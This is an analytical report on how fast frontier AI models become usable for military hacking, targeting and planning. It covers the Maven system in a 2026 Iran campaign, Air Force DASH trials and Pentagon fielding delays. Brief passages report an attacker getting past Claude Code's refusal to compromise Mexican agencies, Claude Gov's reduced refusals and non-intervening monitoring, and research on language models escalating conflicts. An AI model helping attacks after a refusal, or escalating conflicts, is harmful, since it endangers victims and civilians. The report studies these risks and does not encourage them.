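The incidents are strong evidence that a model can attack outside a simulation, since nobody had prepared these agents to attack those particular victims. They are weaker evidence of military usefulness, because breaking into whatever system happens to be open does not show that an agent can reach a specific air-defence network on a given night.

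Criminals can evidently also use models with little preparation, but so far they have mostly used them to do familiar things faster. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that earlier that month officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

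### What is known about use by states

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group carried it out using Claude Code, the company's commercial coding tool. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS, says the group automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the AI agent reportedly did most of the work at each stage, from surveying targets to extracting data.

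Anthropic could observe the campaign because the group was using its service, and outsiders have had to rely largely on Anthropic's account. CSIS calls the case one of the first confirmed examples of its kind but describes the Chinese state's role only as likely. The 80 to 90 percent figure measures Claude's share of the work, and the rest may have included the hardest decisions. Even so, the group apparently used a product that any customer could buy. It didn't need to train a model, and the model it used was much weaker than those of late 2026.

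A single attacker used Claude Code and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. IAPS reports that the attacker compromised hundreds of internal servers in under two months. Claude Code at first refused to help, but CSIS notes that the attacker had a live attack under way 40 minutes after the refusal. The attacker still directed every stage, and CSIS uses the case to argue that fully autonomous attacks remain rare. That argument is fair, but it has less bearing on whether a military needs a long conversion programme, because a military has people to direct the model.

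Reports about the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and secures sensitive government networks, are harder to verify. In April 2026, within weeks of Mythos Preview being announced, Axios cited two unnamed sources in reporting that the agency was using the model. One of them said it was also being used more widely within the Department of Defense. The department, which oversees the NSA, was then trying to cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over terms of use. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with Mythos, though other organisations with access were mainly using it to look for flaws in their own systems.

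In June the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) summarises the story and notes that it relied on anonymous sources and that any use of Mythos in offensive missions was unconfirmed. Curry (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the agency reportedly tried Mythos on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive operations. Some headlines went further, such as Ferreira's (2026) *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. These articles all draw on the *Financial Times* report, so they don't independently confirm it.

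| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code for espionage | Anthropic's published account |
| British agencies have access to Mythos through AISI | Their own statements, according to Axios |
| The NSA had Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Two unnamed sources |
| About six Anthropic engineers worked at the NSA | Unnamed sources |
| The NSA has used Mythos in a live attack | Unconfirmed |

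Two later reports make the NSA's access more credible. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) says that parts of the agency lost access to the newer model in June, which implies that they previously had it. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026), published the same day, cites a US official who said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems. The exercise was defensive. An agency that can find flaws in its own classified systems can look for flaws in similar foreign ones, but the official's statement isn't evidence that it has done so.

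If the reported sequence is accurate, the NSA was exploring offensive use of Mythos about two months after the model was announced. The engineers' presence suggests that some work remained. Curry writes that they were showing officials how to use the model and building custom applications, which software companies often do for large civilian customers too. Outside observers would have struggled to notice any of this, and the public learned about the arrangement because people talked to journalists.

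### What an operation needs besides the model

Even an excellent hacking model is only part of a military cyber operation. The attackers have to know which network matters, what the machines on it do and when disrupting them would help. They have to put the model where it can reach the target, which is difficult if the network isn't connected to the internet. They need servers and communications that don't immediately identify them, and operators to check the model's output and decide what to do when something unexpected happens. A government also has to authorise the attack under its own law and accept the risk of retaliation.

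| Need | What a model can contribute | Civilian counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Target intelligence | Gathering and sorting public information | Security firms survey their clients' networks |
| Access | Finding and exploiting flaws in systems it can reach | Clients give security testers a way in |
| Infrastructure | Help with setting up and managing servers | Cloud companies rent servers to ordinary customers |
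| Operators | Much of the routine work | Security firms employ people with similar skills |
| Legal authority | Nothing | The network's owner gives consent |

Some of this work has no civilian purpose. A security firm has no reason to map a foreign army's command network or keep a hidden foothold there for years. Judged by purpose alone, target intelligence and covert access resemble weaponization more closely than anything done to the model. Both can also take a long time. If a state started collecting intelligence on a well-protected network only after obtaining a frontier model, the delay could be longer than recent estimates of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear bomb.

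Major cyber powers such as the United States, China and Russia can add a new model to an existing operation much as they would any other hacking tool, because they already had intelligence services, trained operators and covert infrastructure before frontier models could hack. IAPS describes a Chinese system that channels newly discovered software flaws to the state, which can report them to the developer or keep them for attacks. China also has cyber ranges where its operators practise attacks on critical infrastructure. Experts cited by IAPS warn that these ranges could produce training data for automated attacks.

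Unlike Iran, a country that already has a nuclear arsenal has done most of the work of weaponization. If it acquired more weapons-grade uranium, it would still need to make the parts, but it wouldn't need to invent the weapon. Established cyber powers are in a similar position with AI. They did the supporting work earlier, for operations that human hackers carried out, so a rival watching for new preparations after a model's release might see none.

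There are two objections to treating these assets as proof that no gap exists. First, a general cyber force may lack intelligence on a particular target, and collecting it can still delay an attack. But any attack on that target would face this delay, with or without AI, so it reflects how well the enemy protects its network, not how far the model is from being a weapon. Second, a better model could require new skills from its operators. The reported presence of engineers at the NSA is some evidence for this, although the two months between announcement and exploration suggest that an experienced agency can learn quickly.

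States without an established cyber force face a larger gap. They may lack operators who can recognise a model's mistakes, and they may have little intelligence on the networks they want to attack. CSIS argues that groups in the middle benefit most from AI, because they know enough to check what a model produces but previously lacked the people to work at scale. Elite services gain less because they were already capable. In CSIS's main Russian example, analysts judged that malware incorporating AI was not meaningfully more effective than older tools.

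The model can also do some of the missing work for these weaker states. A government once needed many skilled people to survey a network, write exploits and move through the network. On Zero Energy, a model did most of that for $168 in a typical run, and running many such attacks at once depends largely on compute. The model cannot supply a source inside a foreign ministry or make the decision to attack. But a government can make that decision in secret, and doesn't have to make it months before the weapon is ready, as it would with an order to build a bomb.

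## Can a general-purpose model plan military operations as released?

Planning an air campaign takes far more information from outside the model than most hacking does. Planners need to know, for example, where the enemy's launchers are today, which aircraft can reach them and whether the building next door is a school. A planning staff analyses intelligence, selects targets and drafts courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out a mission. A model might be ready for one of these jobs but not another.

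The best-documented case is the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a software platform for intelligence and targeting. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at about 6,000 targets after 13 days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

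### From sensor data to an approved target

Maven existed for years before Claude became part of it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over, and the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025.

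The chain starts with sensors. CENTCOM's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. Across the military, the data include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models, which developers often train for one narrow task, search the video and satellite images for objects such as vehicles. They mark possible targets with a yellow box on the user's screen, and human analysts check the labels.

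The platform then puts the information on a single map. Staff previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. When a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack and watch the result in the same program.

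People still run the process around the software. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the steps, drawing on an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff compile a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places forces must not strike. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for individual units. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target.

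| Stage | Who or what mainly does it | Language model's reported part |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images, signals and documents | Satellites, drones, intelligence agencies | None |
| Spotting objects | Computer-vision models, checked by analysts | Finding patterns across thousands of detections |
| Combining the sources | Palantir's platform | Answering questions, analysing documents |
| Proposing and ranking targets | Intelligence staff using Maven | Disputed |
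| Matching weapons to targets | Recommendation algorithm, weapons specialists | Helping to develop courses of action |
| Legal advice and approval | Lawyers and commanders | None |

Users accessed Claude through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, software that connects language models to Maven. CSIS describes tools in the platform that let staff analyse their own documents, set up AI assistants and build new functions without writing code. A former Maven technology chief said language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

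### Did Claude choose targets?

Accounts conflict on Claude's part in proposing targets. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, which summarizes a *Washington Post* report, describes a Claude-based Maven that suggested hundreds of targets during planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The News International, which also carried the *Post*'s story, attributes the account of Maven's targeting role to three people familiar with the system. Kane and Chaudhry, also citing the *Post*, write that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets. Defense One, relying on Joshi, instead describes Claude as an add-on that helps staff work with Maven's other models but doesn't recommend targets directly.

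Both versions could be true, because the *Post*'s sources were describing Maven with Claude inside it. Coordinates come from satellite images and military databases, and a language model can present them in a ranked list without having found them. US officials have been no more specific. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that they credited Maven with identifying priority targets and helping to choose weapons. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

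The strike totals are also inconclusive. An unnamed official told Katrina Manson, for the book *Project Maven*, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If that is right, computer vision would have cut a 100-minute task to 10 minutes, and a language model would have cut it to 2. Computer vision would account for 90 of the 98 minutes saved, though the language model would have removed most of the time that remained.

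Together the two gains would make targeting 50 times faster. According to CSIS, 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, so a fiftyfold increase would be about 5,000, a figure that Manson's book also gives. The campaign never came close to that, and after three weeks it had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Aircraft, munitions or the number of targets worth hitting probably limited the pace more than software speed did.

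Maven's clearest benefit is that it reduces the staff needed for targeting. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of that reduction can't be due to Claude, because the exercises took place in 2023 and 2024, and Palantir didn't announce that it would bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024.

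The campaign's worst known error also originated outside the model. On the first day, an American missile struck a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. The building had once belonged to the military base beside it, but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. Defense One reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and argues that Maven let staff process targets faster than they could verify them. A model's training can't reveal that a particular building has become a school, so somebody has to give the model a current record or recent images and then check its answer. Kane and Chaudhry warn that people may defer too readily to a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates.

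### A custom model in a secure setting

Anthropic built a set of models called Claude Gov, separate from the public version of Claude, for national security customers such as the Pentagon. They refuse less often when given classified material and are better at understanding defence documents, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit over the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, states that the department had used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The Claude in Maven was therefore probably Claude Gov, although press reports usually call it just Claude.

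The safeguards also differed. On the commercial version, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't see, and this monitoring can't affect the model's behaviour.

American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, before the Pentagon began using the dedicated models, so these changes seem to have improved a product that was already useful. The Pentagon first used Claude Gov about four months after Palantir's announcement, which suggests that the changes were fairly quick to make, unless Anthropic had started earlier. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give their cost.

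Most of the changes also resemble work a developer might do for a civilian customer. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Only the handling of classified material has no civilian use, and making a model refuse such material less often falls far short of making it a weapon.

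Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that defence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other tasks. As Anthropic's chief executive, he had an interest in presenting Claude as valuable, and the statement does not measure how good the plans were.

### Testing the plans

The Iran war doesn't provide that measure, because nobody ran the same campaign without a language model. The US Air Force has made more direct comparisons since 2025 in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software companies build tools for one part of managing an air battle, and military personnel then use them in a simulation. The Air Force said AI made planning seven times faster in the first trial, with no more mistakes than people made.

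The second trial, DASH-2, took place in July 2025. Six companies and a team of Air Force engineers had two weeks to write software that chose aircraft and weapons for a given target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan.

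Some of those plans would not have worked. A general involved in the project said the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. The Air Force hasn't published an overall failure rate. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the software made errors at about the same rate as humans. He said about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that fixing one algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 percent.

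A 70 percent rate would leave about three unworkable plans in every ten. If the errors were independent, all ten plans would work only about 3 percent of the time, so somebody would have to find the bad ones. If that took one minute per plan, the tool's speed advantage would fall from 400-fold to about fivefold, which is still a large gain. This estimate assumes that the human planners had checked their own work as they went.

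In September 2025 the Air Force ran DASH-3, which gave American, British and Canadian personnel a harder task: drafting complete courses of action for problems such as protecting a drifting warship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. According to the official results in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

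| Trial | Task | Human staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for a target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; one company's about 70% valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draft a course of action | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under a minute; best tool 97% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, choose weapons and draft plans | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time; quality not published |

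The comparison in DASH-3 favoured the machines in several ways. It set the best of several tools against the average of the human plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that most participants knew air operations but faced problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One had only two years' training. Everybody received about 20 pages of new material, which people under pressure forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. An experienced joint staff working with familiar data would probably have scored well above 48 percent.

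The simulation was also simpler than a war. It didn't fully model weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

These trials are only indirect evidence about frontier models. The Air Force hasn't named the companies, and its published results don't identify the models they used. Their tools may have combined a language model with ordinary planning software. The trials are better evidence of how much work it takes to build a planning tool. Small teams built useful ones in two weeks, but the general who described the errors in DASH-2 said a real system would take longer.

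Later trials combined these steps. In May 2026, an experiment called MASH used different companies' tools together to identify objects, match weapons to them and draft courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes an officer whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six with the software. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further trial in which government-owned software connected the companies' tools, so that the Air Force could swap one for another. Neither account gives the share of plans that would have worked, so DASH-3 remains the best public measure of quality, although the models available in late 2026 are far stronger than those of September 2025.

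Research prototypes come closer to using a model as released. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) summarises two of them. COA-GPT, by Goecks and colleagues, puts military doctrine into the prompt without changing the language model's weights. A commander enters a mission as text or images and gets courses of action within seconds. MilChat, by Liu and colleagues, answers questions about enemy equipment without an internet connection. Its developers adapted Qwen-7B-Chat, a small open-weight Chinese model, by training a small set of added weights on military data. Both prototypes show that adaptation can be modest, but they don't show that the results would hold up in combat.

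DASH tested whether plans were tactically sound, but a sound plan for bombing an airfield might still provoke a much larger war. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes recent simulations of military crises in which frontier models devised strategic responses and assessed the risk of escalation. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a warning from earlier research that language models may escalate conflicts disproportionately, and advice to use them only as aids to human operators. These findings matter most if a government lets a model decide whether to attack, and less after the decision to go to war, when commanders want options for the next day's strikes, as in Iran.

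### Was Maven itself the weaponization step?

One reading of the Iran case is that language models supplied the scarce ability and everything else was supporting infrastructure. Armed forces had satellites, maps and databases long before 2024, but they still needed officers to read the reports, interpret the enemy's intentions and draft the options. Claude could do some of that work after fairly minor changes. The trials also support this reading, because a few programmers could turn general AI methods into a planning tool in two weeks.

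Maven had already cut the staff needed for targeting before Claude arrived, and its data links and computer vision did not depend on a language model. Claude also proved easier to replace than the platform. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had moved all its Maven work to other companies' models by September 2026. The switch shows that several companies' models could fill Claude's role, but because the replacements were also frontier models, it doesn't show that Maven would work equally well without one.

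The opposite reading, that Maven was the weaponization step, fits the four tests of time, cost, visibility and civilian explanation fairly well. Work on Maven had gone on for about seven years before Claude was added, and the contract ceiling later passed $1 billion. Outsiders could follow much of the work through Google's withdrawal, the contracts and the Pentagon's own demonstrations. Palantir sells data software to ordinary businesses, but a company with no military customers has no use for a function that orders an air strike.

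However, Maven mainly turned computer vision and sensor data into a military capability. The Pentagon would have needed to do this work even without frontier models, and it had finished most of it before adding one. A rival watching Maven could have learned that the United States was automating its targeting, but would have had much more trouble noticing when the Pentagon put a better language model into the system, because the sensors, contractor and staff could all stay the same.

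A state without such a platform could use a frontier model to help its engineers write the software. CSIS thinks the US government may already use Claude to write code for Maven, though neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this. The model can't provide satellites, years of target records or officers who know which records are out of date, so a state that wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day has years of work to do, most of it unrelated to the model. An army planning a single raid needs much less. It could give a model its maps, unit lists and doctrine, as COA-GPT's developers did, and have officers check the draft plans the same afternoon.

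## How long does a military take to field a released model?

An army that pasted its maps and unit lists into an ordinary chatbot would send them to a private company's servers. The Pentagon forbids this even for some unclassified material, so fielding each new model includes setting up a separate, protected version, which staff have to wait for. The best public record of how long fielding takes comes from GenAI.mil, a website where the Pentagon's roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models.

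### What the work consists of

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the platform almost nine months later. A former defence official who had worked on preparing models for military use called the process "arduous" in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers must find computing power, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds this environment while the NSA looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

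The finished version runs in a government cloud, separate from OpenAI's commercial service. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that OpenAI does not use the data to train its public models. Pentagon security officials had worried early on about commercial services that stored users' prompts and trained on them.

The Pentagon rates cloud systems by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have both cleared Level 5, the highest for sensitive unclassified data, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Level 5 doesn't cover classified networks. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that frontier models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’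 as Pentagon pushes forward*, 2026). He was apparently talking about the portal's models, since Maven already had a frontier model on classified networks under separate arrangements.

Computing power could become a tighter limit than security. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference that the department and the industry lacked the capacity to put AI into everything. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he told Congress in May that the Pentagon would no longer wait three to five years for new infrastructure. It plans to use existing commercial capacity while it builds its own data centres.

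Even a well-hosted model is of limited use without the military's data. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complaining that too much data sits in separate programmes and databases, where the people who could use it can't reach it. In January, Hegseth gave every part of the department 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data.

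Staff training has mostly followed access, and the Pentagon evidently didn't require it before use. Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 people had received training, or about one for every 40 users. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a hasty launch in December, when a pop-up appeared on staff computers and some employees had not heard of the project.

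### From announcement to arrival

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the project on 9 February 2026, and engineers began work that month. The Pentagon gave no arrival date. In June, an OpenAI official expected the model to arrive in early July, according to Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). The military version, ChatGPT Mil, arrived on 31 August, about eight weeks later than the official expected and 203 days after the announcement. Grok, which Pentagon leaders had promised for "early 2026", arrived on the same day.

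The portal passed one million users in its first two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It had 1.5 million users in June 2026 (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*) and almost 1.7 million in July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

| Date | Event | Users reported |
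|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Gemini | |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth sets a 30-day target for new models | |
| 9 February | OpenAI and the Pentagon announce ChatGPT for the portal | Over 1 million |
| 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 to the public | |
| 14 May | Stanley testifies to Congress | Over 1.2 million |
| 12 June | | 1.5 million |
| 16 June | OpenAI official expects ChatGPT in "early July" | |
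| 2 July | | Almost 1.7 million |
| 31 August | ChatGPT and Grok arrive | 1.7 million |
| 22 September | Mazol estimates about 500,000 heavy users | 1.7 million |

Nearly all of this growth came before ChatGPT and Grok arrived. While those models were delayed, staff could use Gemini, a frontier model that can do much of the same work. A delay in fielding one company's model therefore overstates the delay in getting the general capability.

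Mazol's figure of 1.7 million users counts everyone who has ever used the portal, and only about 29 percent of them seem to use it nearly every day. The total had hardly changed since July, which suggests that Mazol was quoting an old number. In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from a top Pentagon official. The two figures conflict, because the number of people who have ever used the site cannot be smaller than the number who used it in one week.

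### The 30-day target

In his AI strategy memo of 9 January, Hegseth ordered Stanley's office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable "within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). He made speed a primary criterion for choosing future models and wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He also gave a monthly Barrier Removal Board the power to waive any requirement not set by law, and listed security authorisations, testing and contracting among the "blockers" to eliminate.

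The first OpenAI model on the portal arrived far too late to meet this target. ChatGPT Mil launched with what a source told DefenseScoop was "5.4 Terra", apparently GPT-5.4. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on 5 March (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*), 179 days earlier, so the delay was about six times the target. On the day the military version launched, OpenAI was due to retire the same model from Codex, its coding tool, for people signed in with ChatGPT accounts (OpenAI, 2026, *Release Notes*). Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface.

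Some of those 179 days went toward work that the Pentagon will not have to repeat for every model. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* notes that GPT-5.4 reached other federal users on a government cloud in June, about three months after its release. It took another two to three months to reach the military portal. The two projects may have used different infrastructure, but the dates suggest that the Pentagon's own requirements accounted for a large part of the wait.

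An update to an approved product is a fairer test of a 30-day target. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Terra, the successor to GPT-5.4, when it cut the model's price on 30 July. On 31 August, 32 days later, DefenseScoop's source said Pentagon staff would get the model "soon". The Pentagon had therefore missed the target for this update too, though possibly by only a few days or weeks.

Officials could reply that the memo set no date by which the 30-day schedule had to be working. Stanley told Congress that the quickest contracts now take 45 days, down from years, so a new supplier seems unlikely to meet the schedule unless the Pentagon signs the contract before the model comes out. The political pressure isn't new. Defense One (2026) points out that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also emphasised rapid adoption of commercial models, though with less specific plans.

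The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the newest models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as a model released 179 days earlier can. With a 30-day lag, the ratio would be about 1.2. A team attacking a well-defended network would probably notice the difference, though a clerk summarising contracts may not.

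### Replacing Anthropic's models

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use also led to an unplanned test of how quickly the Pentagon could replace one commercial model with another. Around the start of March 2026, it formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. In May, it reached agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on classified networks (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

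On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest was on track to move by the end of the month. According to Vincent's report of the briefing, Maven had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Maven, the most important system, moved within about four and a half months of the formal designation, including time to negotiate with new suppliers.

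This swap was easier than fielding a first model because Maven's users, data links and secure computers were already in place, and staff knew what they wanted a model to do. But the Pentagon had made the job harder by relying on a single supplier, which Michael called a mistake. Hegseth's strategy requires modular systems so that the department can replace components at commercial speed. A future swap could be much faster if several approved models are already running side by side.

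Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster. He was in charge of the switch and a party to the dispute, so he had reason to describe it favourably. The Pentagon has not published figures on errors or lost working time during the move. Even so, a large military took months to replace a model embedded in wartime systems, much less than the seven years it spent building Maven.

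### Four hours of work in 20 minutes

An approved model can still be less useful than its commercial version. At the conference where Michael spoke, an unnamed US official told Vincent that they could do as much work in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents, connect other software to the models or use them inside an email inbox.

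This is one person's estimate, and the comparison involves different models as well as different systems. The complaint about agents also seems to conflict with other evidence. In April, a senior official said staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, and in July the military was training sailors to build them. Those agents may be simpler than the ones meant in the complaint, or some users may lack access to the tools.

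The complaint still shows that a deployment can meet its deadline and miss most of the benefit. If the Pentagon had put GPT-5.4 on the portal on 4 April, 30 days after its release, this official would still have been copying text in and out of a browser window. Another official at the conference had tried to change habits more crudely, by refusing to look at any of the team's work that had not gone through AI at least once.

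### Why armed forces adopt technology slowly

Research on military innovation helps explain the gap between getting a model and using it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to adopt it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both money and reorganisation, and few navies adopted them. A commercial AI model is relatively cheap for any one customer, so reorganisation should be the larger obstacle.

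Stanley's account of Maven supports this. Maven's first computer-vision models worked, but Stanley told Congress that even the best ones "mean nothing inside a broken workflow". The project progressed after engineers joined military units and redesigned the tools around how those units made decisions. A new language model can help write such tools, but someone still has to learn how the unit works and persuade it to change.

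Scholars disagree about what makes armed forces change. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), emphasised civilian leaders who intervene when they fear a threat. Hegseth's memo is an intervention of this kind, and access to AI did expand quickly. Mazol said only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gave more weight to senior officers who create new career paths so that younger officers who practise the new methods can be promoted. That process takes many years, and a 30-day deadline does little to speed it up.

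### Whether the delay works like weaponization

GPT-5.4 took 179 days to reach GenAI.mil, which is within the range of recent estimates of how long Iran would need to turn its uranium into a bomb. But much of the fielding delay comes from rules that the military imposes on itself. An implosion bomb fails if its detonators are badly timed, whereas a model that skips the NSA's tests runs just as well as one that has passed them, though the military accepts a greater risk of leaks, break-ins or bad output. Hegseth openly accepts this trade in his memo, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

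A government at war would probably accept more of that risk. During the Iran campaign, Maven's teams met requests from US Central Command for commercial data in under 24 hours, and Stanley reported a fourfold increase in users and an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption. These figures show that a military can rapidly expand an existing system during a war, but not that it could build one from nothing in the same time. Rosen doubted that forces in combat have much opportunity to learn and retrain. A waiver also wouldn't fix shortages of computing power or badly kept records.

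Outsiders can follow GenAI.mil because the Pentagon advertises it, but most of the work on the portal is routine administration, so following it reveals little about preparations for war. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use OpenAI's models for combat, and OpenAI added that ChatGPT was a poor fit because it needs connectivity and computing power. The move away from Anthropic mattered more to combat operations, but the public knows how far it had progressed mainly because Michael told reporters. A Senate bill would require large AI contractors to report on their security practices and incidents, but the reports would go to the Pentagon.

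A rival that saw a military preparing a released model for use would learn little about its intent, because banks do much the same work. Only governments have classified networks, but civilian agencies also use secure clouds, and GPT-5.4 reached those agencies first.

The delay also varies too much within a single country for rivals to rely on it. An agency that already has secure computers, cleared engineers and an urgent use for a model can start using it much sooner than an office portal for three million people can offer it. ChatGPT took almost seven months from announcement to reach GenAI.mil, whereas the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement.

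## Which military uses still need separate engineering?

Hacking and planning happen on computers, where a frontier model already runs. A model that steers a drone into a moving tank has to run on a small chip aboard the drone, often without a radio link. Engineers have to build such a model separately, and the best evidence of how they do it comes from the war in Ukraine.

### What a drone needs on board

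Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine using live video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, describes the link to the operator as the critical weakness of today's unmanned vehicles, because jamming, hills or distance can cut it. Once the pilot has flown the drone within range and picked a target, software can take over the final approach, tracking the target and steering towards it even if the link fails.

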